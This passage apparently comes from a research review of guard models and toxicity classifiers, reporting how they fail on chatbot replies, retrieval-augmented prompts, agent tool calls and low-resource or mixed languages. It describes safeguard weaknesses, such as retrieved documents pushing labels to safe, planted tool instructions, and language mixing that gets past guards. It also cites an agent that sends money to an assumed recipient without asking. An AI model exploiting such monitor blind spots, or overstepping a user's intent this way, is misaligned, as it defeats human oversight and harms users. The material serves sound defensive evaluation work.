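| ToxiGen | Statements written by GPT-3 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| HSTA | Tweets | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
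| MovieReview | Film reviews | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tweets and online comments, the usual training data for toxicity classifiers, were among the worst substitutes for ToxicChat. ConvAbuse was the best, with an F1 23 points higher than Jigsaw's. Lin and colleagues describe ConvAbuse as toxic output from three conversational agents, but the abuse in it came from users and was directed at the agents, so people were writing to a machine, as in ToxicChat.

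The evidence that ConvAbuse is the best of these sources is weaker than it looks in the table. Its F1 was only 4 points higher than that of RealToxicityPrompts, and had a standard deviation of 8 points across the five runs. The evidence that it is better than Jigsaw is much stronger.

The mixture did worse than ConvAbuse or RealToxicityPrompts alone, even though it contained both. It caught only 5 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 32 per cent for ConvAbuse. ToxiGen caught 80 per cent, but it flagged far too much in general. A plausible explanation is that the tweets, comments and film reviews in the mixture trained the model to treat text without abusive words as harmless. Pooling also helped very little in the previous section's Twitter experiments when the pool left out the target dataset. For a chatbot filter, a small amount of data from real chatbot users is probably more useful than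 another large collection of comments.

Some of the 20-point gap between ConvAbuse and ToxicChat comes from the labels. A model trained on ToxicChat learns how the dataset's four annotators judge borderline cases, and it scores higher on the test when it agrees with them.

The dataset also covers only two weeks of use of one demo, and more than 99 per cent of it is in English. People who tried Vicuna in its first weeks may have been more interested in testing its limits than the average chatbot user is today. Using Perspective to skip easy cases probably made comment filters look slightly better than they were, because the toxic messages it removed from the test were the ones that comment filters are most likely to miss. These limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.28 and 0.72.

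Lin and colleagues also tried using Vicuna's reply to predict whether a request was toxic. The reply alone gave an F1 of 0.63, higher than any model trained on another source achieved from the request itself, perhaps because a stock refusal indicates a toxic request. The request and reply together gave 0.73, not significantly better than the 0.72 from the request alone.

### Text written by the assistant

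Guard models also check the chatbot's replies, which differ from both public posts and user requests. In *ShareChat*, the average user message has 135 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average reply has 1,115. Replies also tend to be fluent and formal, and a harmful one may be a well-organised list of instructions with a disclaimer at the top.

Yan and colleagues ran two common classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI Moderation, on their set of conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Detoxify is an open toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data.

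| Classifier | User turns flagged | Assistant turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI Moderation did on all five platforms, while OpenAI Moderation flagged more assistant turns on every platform except Claude, which contributed only 946 conversations. Someone who relied on Detoxify would conclude that users are more than twice as toxic as chatbots, whereas someone who used OpenAI Moderation would conclude that chatbots are slightly more toxic than users.

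Yan and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers are calibrated differently for the styles of users and assistants. They may also measure different things, since Detoxify mainly detects rude language, while OpenAI Moderation also covers sexual and violent content, which a chatbot can produce in polite prose. Nobody labelled the turns by hand, so the comparison doesn't show which classifier was more accurate. People also choose which conversations to share, so the rates may be lower than in private use.

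The correct label can also depend on whether the user or the chatbot is speaking. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines harmful user input as a query that raises a potentially harmful topic or is meant to get an unsafe answer, and harmful output as content that gives the user harmful information or advice. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a paper on a guard model for chatbot replies, gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but a reply that refuses or explains how fire investigators work is safe.

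This distinction also affects how people interpret ToxicChat's labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of those labels under a policy based on whether the reply enables harm. Many of the disagreements between the audit and the original labels involved jailbreak attempts that the chatbot had refused or conversations with a missing reply. The original annotators had judged the request, so both labels could be right.

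Chatbot responses seem harder to classify than user prompts. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 16 guard models on the prompts and responses in WildGuardTest, a set of chatbot exchanges. Every model's F1 was 5 to 14 points lower on the responses. Part of this gap may be due to prevalence, since only 17 per cent of the responses are unsafe, which makes high precision difficult.

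Another reason is that a guard model can often guess correctly whether a reply is harmful without reading it, because harmful requests and harmful replies tend to occur together. In *ShareChat*, the user's and assistant's average toxicity scores in a conversation had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.66, depending on the platform and the classifier.

Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut directly. Their guard scores a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it, so the operator can stop the reply partway through. They first trained it on 478,532 replies. Of the harmful ones, 98 per cent were harmful from the first token, so they did little to teach the guard to wait for the content.

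They then built 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard should have flagged only the harmful reply, which it did in 13.9 per cent of pairs. It flagged both replies in 46 per cent and neither in 40 per cent. It never flagged only the safe one. A guard that classified the replies themselves, but did so poorly, would sometimes have flagged only the safe one, so this pattern suggests that it was classifying the prompt. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

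The developers trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 further replies, with safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, and averaged its weights with those of the original. F1 on six tests of chatbot replies rose from 0.73 to 0.84, and false positives fell by 38 per cent. Some of that gain may not carry over to new data, because the added examples targeted mistakes that the guard had made on the same six tests. Averaging also made the model miss more harm that began mid-reply. In an earlier round of training, the averaged model caught 48 per cent of such harm, compared with 73 per cent for the retrained copy alone.

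Classifiers also continue to rely on keyword shortcuts when applied to assistant text. Lenin and colleagues found false alarms on replies that used "coke" for the drink, "shoot" for photography, or the phrase "kill the lights".

### Guard models on ToxicChat

ToxicChat is still a standard test for guard models, but researchers now score it differently. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) describes a common procedure that uses a later version of the dataset, with 2,853 human-labelled test messages, and treats a message as harmful if it is labelled as toxic or as a jailbreak. By this count, 362 are harmful. Recent scores are therefore only roughly comparable with those from 2023.

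| Guard model | F1 on ToxicChat prompts | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | In-house |
| WildGuard | 0.71 | WildGuardTrain, a public dataset |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.74 | In-house |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 0.79 | Includes ToxicChat's training half |
| RealGuard-8B | 0.81 | Includes ToxicChat's training half |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.69 or 0.83 | In-house |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (4B) | 0.85 | Prompts organised around a written policy |

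The gpt-oss-safeguard score comes from *Exstill* (2026), and the score for HaloGuard 1.0, which screens requests, comes from its developers. The other scores come from Liu and colleagues, who developed RealGuard.

Guard models do much better than the comment filters of 2023, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. Training on ToxicChat does not seem necessary for a high score, since HaloGuard 1.0 and the better of Qwen3Guard's two results beat both models known to have been trained on it. But these scores are weak evidence that guard models transfer well to new chatbots. ToxicChat has been public since 2023, and *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data of Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard only as "in-house", so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes ToxicChat. Llama Guard 4's score also suggests that a classifier built for chatbots will not necessarily work on every chatbot's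 users.

Qwen3Guard's F1 on ToxicChat rises from 0.69 to 0.83 when its "controversial" label counts as safe instead of harmful. On Aegis, another set of prompts, the same change lowers F1 from 0.92 to 0.76. *Exstill* reports the better of the two scores for each benchmark, which is fine for showing what the model can do. But an operator with a new chatbot and no labelled messages would have to guess whether to count "controversial" as safe or harmful.

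### Guard models on public text

Most of the texts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues are sentences from the web, so it tests transfer in the opposite direction, from chatbot requests to web text. The table gives recall by category for two guard models and for EthicalEye, a much smaller classifier.

| Model | Violence | Harassment | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 98% | 78% | 76% |
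| Llama Guard 4 | 81% | 19% | 12% |
| EthicalEye | 19% | 90% | 92% |

Llama Guard 4 and EthicalEye have almost opposite strengths. Much of Llama Guard's low recall probably reflects its policy, since its developers built it to catch dangerous content rather than swearing. The Perspective-based labels also favour classifiers built on a similar definition of toxicity. But if a news site that has to replace Perspective by the end of 2026 switched to Llama Guard 4 without adding another filter, it would probably stop catching most of the harassment and swearing that Perspective used to flag.

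## Earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool calls

Whether a message is harmful can depend on what came before it. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless on its own but not as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?"

A classifier may fail because it lacks context it needs, as when a comment filter receives an answer without the question. It may also change its label when given additional text that should make no difference, such as a harmless encyclopedia article.

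For a classifier that reads only the latest message, missing context has the same effect as concept shift, because the same words have different correct labels in different conversations. Irrelevant context is closer to covariate shift. Giving a classifier more text helps with missing context but makes irrelevant context more likely.

### Offensive replies in friendly conversations

Dinan and colleagues tested a BERT classifier fine-tuned on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Its F1 for offensive messages was 0.83 on held-out Wikipedia comments. They then asked crowd workers to write messages that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online, and mixed these with harmless remarks from a collection of small talk. On this test, F1 fell to 0.68.

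About one message in ten was offensive in both tests, so prior shift explains little of the fall. The classifier mainly missed more of the offensive messages. Its recall was 59 per cent on the first batch of new messages, compared with 82 per cent on Wikipedia, while its precision fell only from 85 to 79 per cent. One likely reason is that only 18 per cent of the new offensive messages contained a word from a list of common obscenities. Adding the new messages to the training data raised F1 on the new test to 0.88 and lowered it by about one point on Wikipedia.

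The paper also reports an F1 of 0 for the Wikipedia classifier on a separate "adversarial" test. For this test, workers kept only offensive messages that the classifier had labelled safe, so its recall and F1 had to be zero.

In the experiment on context, workers read part of a friendly conversation and added an offensive reply that two classifiers labelled safe. The classifiers received only the reply, not the conversation. In one example, a person mentions working at a gas station, and the other answers that they need to follow their dream of not working in one. Fewer than 2 per cent of these replies contained an obscenity, and they were shorter than the standalone messages. Workers also found the task easier, getting an average of 2.9 messages out of 5 past the classifiers, compared with 1.6 in the last round of standalone messages, even though one classifier had received more training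 in between.

Dinan and colleagues then trained new classifiers on these replies, with and without the earlier turns:

| Classifier | F1 with earlier turns | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| BERT, conversation as one block of text | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| BERT, reply marked off from earlier turns | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Context helped BERT most when the input marked where the reply began. Context made fastText much worse because it averages the representations of all the words it receives. If a long friendly conversation comes before a short hostile reply, the reply has little effect on the average. Context therefore helps only a classifier that can relate the reply to what came before.

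BERT scored 0.59 when given only the reply, which seems high for replies whose offensiveness is supposed to depend on the conversation. Some replies were probably offensive on their own. The offensive and harmless replies also came from different data collections, so differences in style may have helped BERT tell some of them apart.

### Replies that are harmful only in context

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built a stricter test called DiaSafety. It contains about 11,500 message-reply pairs in which every reply is harmless when read alone. A typical reply is "I think so", which becomes unsafe when it answers the claim that all Black people are violent.

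Most of the message-reply pairs came from Reddit, and the rest came from existing datasets and chatbots of the time. Annotators first read each reply alone, and the researchers kept only those that seemed safe. For most categories, annotators then labelled the reply again with the preceding message in view. The dataset covers five kinds of unsafe reply. Sun and colleagues defined a sixth, expressing views on sensitive topics, but collected no data for it because they considered it too subjective.

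They trained RoBERTa classifiers on these pairs, once with the preceding message and once without:

| Category | What the reply does | F1 with context | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | Mocks or insults the user indirectly | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Risk ignorance | Overlooks a danger to the user's health, such as suicidal thoughts | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Unauthorised expertise | Gives medical advice without being qualified | 0.95 | 0.91 |
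| Toxicity agreement | Endorses a toxic statement | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Biased opinion | Expresses prejudice about a group the user mentioned | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The average F1 over these categories and the safe replies was 0.84 with context and 0.71 without. Context helped most with indirect insults. It helped little with medical advice, because that is easy to recognise from the reply alone.

The two highest scores, for medical advice and toxic agreement, may overstate RoBERTa's ability. The researchers labeled those categories with other classifiers, after checking a sample by hand, so RoBERTa only had to reproduce fairly simple patterns. People labeled the other three categories and did not agree very well, with a kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

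Sun and colleagues also ran existing tools on DiaSafety. The scores below are macro F1 for a simple choice between safe and unsafe:

| Classifier | Reply only | Preceding message and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Detoxify | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Perspective API | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The classifier from Dinan and colleagues | – | 0.59 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier | – | 0.67 |
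| RoBERTa trained on DiaSafety | – | 0.86 |

The low scores in the "reply only" column, like the zero in the adversarial test, result almost entirely from how the data was built. Perspective labelled most of the replies safe, as had the annotators who saw only the replies.

Joining the user's message to the chatbot's reply raised Detoxify and Perspective to only 7 to 8 points above random labels. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic user messages, which would mean the tools were largely flagging the user's words rather than the reply. The tools' F1 on safe replies also fell from 0.70 to about 0.60, which fits this explanation. Such a filter would often flag a chatbot for calmly disagreeing with a racist user. Lenin and colleagues found the same problem in a modern guard model, which tended to flag both the safe and the harmful reply to the same prompt.

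The last three classifiers in the table were all trained on data that included context, but only the one trained on DiaSafety did well. Many unsafe replies in the other two classifiers' training data are recognisable on their own, so a classifier can do well in training while largely ignoring the context. A classifier that accepts earlier turns as input may therefore make little use of them.

Earlier training on public comments may hurt a classifier's performance on dialogue. After fine-tuning on DiaSafety, Detoxify scored 0.80, 6 points lower than the RoBERTa classifier, which didn't have that earlier training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the RoBERTa result combines five classifiers, one for each category. Sun and colleagues recommend checking each reply twice, first alone with an ordinary toxicity classifier and then in context with one trained to judge replies in context.

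DiaSafety has only one message of context per reply, and its replies date from 2021 or earlier. It shows that context can determine a reply's label, but not how often this happens in chatbots today.

### Harmless documents that change the label

Many chatbots look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If a guard model checks the whole prompt, it receives these passages too.

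If a user asks how to forge a prescription and the software adds five encyclopedia paragraphs on the history of pharmacies, the request is as harmful as before, so the guard model's label should stay the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how often added documents change the label.

They call each change a flip. If x is the user's question, x_RAG is the same question with documents added, and g is the guard model, a flip occurs when g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG). The **flip rate** is the share of inputs on which this happens:

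flip rate = number of flips / number of inputs

For a guard model that checks replies, the reply y stays the same and only the question changes, so a flip occurs when g(x, y) ≠ g(x_RAG, y). Calculating the flip rate requires no labels, so operators can easily measure it on their own data. But the rate counts corrections and new mistakes equally, and operators need correct labels to find out which flips are for the worse.

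She et al. tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, along with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are general language models that they prompted to act as guards. They took 6,795 harmful requests from seven existing benchmarks and added the five most relevant passages from English Wikipedia to each. Eight language models then answered these prompts, producing about 54,000 replies.

On average, the documents changed 10.9 per cent of judgements on requests and 8.4 per cent of judgements on replies. All the requests were harmful, so every flip from "unsafe" to "safe" was a new mistake, and these made up an average of 72 per cent of the flips on requests. The researchers checked 150 flips on replies by hand and found that 64 per cent made the judgement worse.

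Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on requests, at 24 per cent. For every 100 harmful requests, the added documents made it miss about 22 that it had caught before and catch about 2 that it had missed. When it checked replies, however, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards. The smaller gpt-oss model was among the most stable on requests and the least stable on replies. An operator therefore cannot assume that a guard that is stable in one role will be stable in the other.

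#### Why the labels change

One document was enough to cause most of the flips, which suggests that input length was not the main cause. For the smaller gpt-oss model, the flip rate on replies was 12.4 per cent with one document and 15.5 per cent with eight. Extra documents affected the direction of the flips in some models. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips on requests that were for the worse rose from 55 per cent with one document to 95 per cent with ten.

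Random Wikipedia passages also caused flips, somewhat fewer than relevant passages did in most tests but more when Llama Guard 4 checked requests. A different search method reduced flips but did not eliminate them.

In a second set of 1,569 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, the documents changed about 14 per cent of judgements. About two thirds of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", close to the 72 per cent for harmful requests. The documents seem to push labels towards "safe" whether or not the request is harmful. This reduces false alarms, but it also means that some harmful requests are missed.

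She and colleagues suggest that guard models associate encyclopedic text with safety, or that they default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. Lowering the cut-off would fix only part of the problem, because the scores don't all move by the same amount in the same direction. Roughly three in ten flips go from safe to unsafe.

#### Two remedies that helped little

The researchers first let the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer before answering. Its flip rate fell by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on replies. Longer reasoning takes more time and computing power, and in about 20 per cent of cases the smaller model ran out of tokens before answering.

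They also rewrote the guard's instructions to tell the model that the input might contain retrieved documents and that it should ignore them. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five models on requests and for all five on replies. But for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests were for the worse.

A simpler option is to withhold the documents from the guard. The software that adds them still has the user's original question, so it can send the guard the question alone, or the question and the reply. This avoids the flips that She and colleagues measured, but the guard can no longer detect harmful content in the documents.

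The study covers five guard models and one collection of documents. Part of the effect may come from the template around the question and documents, since the template changes along with them. The exact rates will probably differ for other systems, but an operator can measure its own flip rate without labelling data.

### Testing on realistic harmless conversations

Long conversations also surround a harmful message with harmless text. A detector for such conversations must also be tested on harmless ones, and the choice of these can determine whether it looks excellent or unusable. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, using a detector that scores a few user turns at a time.

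The detector adds "Sure", the start of a compliant reply, to the user's text. It then calculates the direction in which a language model's parameters would have to change to make that word more likely, and compares this direction with the typical one for known harmful requests. The conversation's score is the highest score of any group of turns.

The harmful test set had 537 conversations in which people tried to get harmful help from a chatbot. The first of two harmless sets had 183 conversations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about topics such as cooking and travel. The second had 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, chosen to match the harmful ones in length. The results below are for groups of three turns. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

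| Harmless conversations | ROC-AUC | Share flagged at the same cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Real | 0.76 | 90.9% |

A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have expected the classifier to flag about one in eleven harmless conversations, but in practice it would have flagged ten in eleven.

Average precision fell even more steeply, from 0.99 to 0.43, partly because harmful conversations made up about 75 per cent of the synthetic test and 21 per cent of the real one. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it better measures how much harder the real conversations were.

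Two other differences complicate the comparison. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two turns. Longer conversations give the detector more chances to produce a high score, so length alone would raise the number of false positives. The WildChat sample also included some conversations with text designed to get around a chatbot's rules. Sheta and colleagues counted these as harmless because they are a normal part of real traffic, but some of the flags may have been justified. Neither difference seems likely to explain most of the 91 per cent false positive rate.

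More context made this detector worse. On the real conversations, its ROC-AUC was 0.81 when it scored one user turn at a time, 0.76 with three turns and 0.74 with all the user's turns. The researchers think that harmless turns dilute the signal from a harmful one, much as friendly small talk seems to have done for fastText. But when they built the detector on a Qwen model instead of Llama 3.1, using all the turns worked best, although every setting was close to guessing. Developers therefore have to test each detector to find the right amount of context.

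For comparison, they gave Llama Guard 3 the same user turns without the chatbot's replies. It scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. They note that this task is narrower than the one Llama Guard was built for, since it can normally check the replies too.

### Guard models on agent records

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a search engine or a payment service, and read what the tool returns. The harm may then come from an action rather than from anything the user or the model writes.

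*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list has three people with that name: a colleague, a former classmate and a gym trainer. The agent assumes the user means the colleague and sends the money without asking. None of the messages contains anything a chat filter would normally look for.

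The paper treats the full record of a task as a series of steps t₁, …, tₙ, where each step tᵢ consists of an action aᵢ and an observation oᵢ, meaning whatever came back from the tool. A record is unsafe if at least one step is unsafe:

unsafe record ⇔ there is some i for which tᵢ is unsafe

Guard models trained on chat usually classify the last message in a conversation, so they can miss an unsafe step in the middle if the final message is polite, such as "The money has been sent".

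#### Whole records

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory, compares guard models on 1,000 records from a benchmark called ATBench. The records average nine turns and almost 4,000 tokens, and 49.7 per cent are unsafe.

| Model | Built for | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Chat | 0.4% | 51.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Chat | 3.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Chat | 30.9% | 58.1% |
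| ShieldAgent | Agent records | 81.4% | 62.5% |
| AgentDoG 1.0 (4B) | Agent records | 88.9% | 64.0% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | Agent records | 80.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | General use | 87.1% | 73.7% |

Labelling every record safe would give an accuracy of 50.3 per cent, and Qwen3Guard labelled almost all of them safe. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged about five records, two of them correctly. Yet it has some of the best scores on chatbot requests in the previous section.

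The guards built for agents catch far more, but they also raise many false alarms. By the same kind of calculation, AgentDoG 1.0 flagged about 60 per cent of the safe records and AgentDoG 1.5 about 35 per cent. Using either to block actions automatically would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

Training on agent records seems to be the main reason for the higher recall. AgentDoG 1.5 is Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the model had a recall of 21 per cent and an accuracy of 46 per cent. ATBench favours AgentDoG, though, because the laboratory generated the training and test records by similar methods. On R-Judge, a benchmark from other researchers, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 81 to 92 per cent, a smaller but still useful gain.

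AgentDoG 1.0 had an accuracy of 92.8 per cent on the 500-record version of ATBench used in the earlier AgentDoG paper, but only 64.0 per cent on the 1,000-record version. This suggests that it had partly learned the characteristics of the first version, since Gemini 3 Flash, which had no vote on that version's labels, scored about 76 per cent on both. GPT-5.2 also fell, from 90.0 to 69.0 per cent, so the new records may be harder. But GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose votes helped set the labels in the first version, which may have inflated its earlier score.

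#### One action at a time

Checking the record after an agent has finished is too late to stop a payment it has already made. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models can judge a single tool call before the agent makes it. The guard receives the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed call. The table shows the share of unsafe calls that each guard caught, counting calls labelled "controversial" as unsafe.

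| Guard model | Openly harmful requests | Tampered tasks | Harmless requests with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 8% | 2% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The records come from three existing agent benchmarks: AgentHarm, ASB and AgentDojo. In the last column, the user's request is harmless, but a tool returns text containing someone else's instructions, which the agent may follow.

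The two chat-trained guards did well when the user openly asked for something harmful, because such requests resemble their training data. They missed nearly every case in which the request was innocent and only the action was wrong. On the AgentDojo records, Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 70.6 per cent, slightly below the 71.1 per cent that labelling every call safe would have given.

TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues built for this task, judges whether the request is harmful, then whether the proposed action is linked to planted instructions, and finally whether the action is safe. Its training data included ASB records from other subject areas, so the middle column is only partly a test of transfer. The training data included no records from AgentHarm or AgentDojo, so its 89 per cent on AgentDojo is better evidence of transfer.

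#### A difference that guard models miss

Sometimes the only sign of danger is in a tool's description. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of multi-step tool use that covers 12 kinds of risk, from privacy leaks to operational failures. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses pairs of records from this benchmark with identical messages and final actions. In the unsafe record of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information.

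They then checked how often a guard model gave the unsafe record a higher risk score. None of the three guards they tested did better than chance. On other pairs, where one record contained openly harmful content, the guards ranked more than 70 per cent correctly.

The models' scores did not reflect the difference between safe and unsafe records, but their internal activations did. Jiao and Anderson searched the activations at each layer for a direction that separated the two. In the best layer of the guard models, this direction ranked up to 94 per cent of new pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, so the direction does not respond to just any incomplete description. It may still represent something narrower than danger, such as an incomplete description of the tool in use.

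They used this finding to build a detector called TACIT. In its simplest form, it takes the activations x from one layer of a language model that has processed the whole record and calculates a risk score with a small set of learned weights u and a constant c:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u · x + c)))

The language model itself doesn't change. A more elaborate version combines several layers. Jiao and Anderson trained that version on records from all six benchmarks below, then repeated the experiment six times, leaving one benchmark out of training each time. The table gives macro F1. A guard that labels every record safe scores about 0.33 when half the records are unsafe.

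| Test benchmark | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.0 | TACIT, benchmark in training | TACIT, benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| ASSEBench | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| ATBench | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| AgentDojo | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| TraceSafe | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.66 |

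AgentDoG was excellent on R-Judge but did worse than the chat-trained Llama Guard 3 on AgentDojo and TraceSafe. TACIT had the highest average of any guard in the comparison, but its score on a benchmark fell by an average of 20 points when that benchmark was left out of training. On TraceSafe its score fell by 38 points, which put it level with Llama Guard 3. The figures in the last column come from a slightly different selection of records, but the other guards' scores changed by only about a point on average between the two selections.

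These losses are about as large as those seen when researchers moved toxicity classifiers between social platforms. Training on agent records fixes much of the mismatch between chat and tool use, but a guard can still depend on the tools and risks in its training data. AgentDoG 1.5 received further training on the record formats of two other agent systems, Codex and OpenClaw, before it was tested on them. Its accuracy was then 80 and 84 per cent. An operator who connects an agent to new tools will probably need to collect labelled records from those tools and train the guard further on them.

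## Why performance falls in other languages

Labelled examples of harmful text are scarce in most languages, so developers often train a safety classifier mainly on English and use it for other languages too. When Ren and colleagues moved a classifier from English tweets to French and Arabic ones, the change of language reduced performance less than the change of dataset. But French and Arabic are both common on the web, and losses can be much larger in low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training.

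### How training in one language carries over

**Cross-lingual transfer** means using what a model learned in one language to classify text in another. It depends on the base model, which learns from unlabelled text before it is fine-tuned to detect harm. XLM-R, a common base model from Meta, learned by filling in missing words in text from 100 languages, with one vocabulary and one set of parameters for all of them. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called a representation. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, even in different languages.

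Fine-tuning then adds a boundary between harmful and harmless representations. Suppose that one direction in these representations corresponds to how threatening a sentence is, and that d is a sentence's position along it. After training on English, the classifier's score might be

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−3(d − 1)))

With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags anything with d above 1. Here is what might happen to the threat "I'll burn your house down" in three languages:

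- In English, d is 2.0 and the score is 0.95.
- In Spanish, d is 1.8 and the score is 0.92. The classifier flags the threat even though it never trained on a labelled Spanish example.
- In Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, d is 0.7 and the score is 0.29. The base model learned little Ewe, so it places the threat too close to harmless text, and the classifier misses it.

In practice, a model's representation of a text also depends on the language. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, translated the same harmful requests into 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's representations for each language. The averages differed enough to sort the languages into eight clusters, with related languages often close together. They then fine-tuned classifiers on Hindi, Chinese or both, and tested them on six languages from each of two clusters. The table gives the average F1 over six benchmarks.

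| Training language | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Each classifier outperformed the other in its own cluster, but only slightly. On Sindhi, a classifier trained only on Hindi did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi (0.861 vs. 0.856). Labelled data in a related language can therefore be nearly as useful as data in the target language, at least when both the training and test texts are machine-translated, as they were here.

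Some classifiers transfer far better than others. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared guard models and moderation services on English and multilingual versions of the same tests, including RTP-LX, which covers toxic language, and MultiJail, which consists of harmful requests to chatbots. The table gives F1 scores.

| Classifier | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, multilingual | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual |
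|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| MD-Judge | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Perspective API | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Aegis-Defensive and MD-Judge were both trained mainly on English data and scored almost the same in English. On the two multilingual tests, MD-Judge lost around 50 points, while Aegis-Defensive lost 1 point on one and 11 on the other. An operator can't predict from an English score how well a classifier will do in other languages.

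### Fragments, rare languages and mixed writing

Before a language model processes a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually stay whole, while words in less common languages often break into several fragments that mean little on their own. The base model then has to infer the meaning from these fragments, with fewer examples to learn from.

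Bansal and Mishra think splitting words into fragments explains why their larger classifier did worst in Icelandic, with an average F1 of 0.83. It scored 0.86 in both Galician and Slovenian, which also use the Latin alphabet and were also absent from its training data. Icelandic words have many different endings, which leads to more fragments. However, Slovenian words also have many endings, and the researchers didn't test fragmentation separately.

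Languages also differ greatly in how much text is available for training. FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages, has about 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic. A base model trained on such a collection would have few examples of an Amharic slur, let alone of the different ways people use it.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolated the effect of language by translating only the user's request in a set of agent records, leaving the agent's actions and the correct labels the same. Small guard models changed their verdicts more often as the language became rarer, while the leading large models barely changed theirs.

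Many people also mix languages within a message, which is called code-switching. Kumar and colleagues tested guards on English, translated and mixed versions of the same dataset. MD-Judge's F1 was 0.83 in English, 0.43 in translation and 0.74 on mixed text. It probably did better on mixed text than in translation because it could still use the remaining English words. On another test, in which requests mix languages to get past safeguards, its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.50, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at 0.80.

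An attacker can also put a harmful question in one language between two harmless questions in others. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, wrote 100 prompts in this style, half of them entirely safe, using Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. Llama Guard 3 classified 62 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their own system, which translates each part into English before classifying it, classified 83 per cent correctly.

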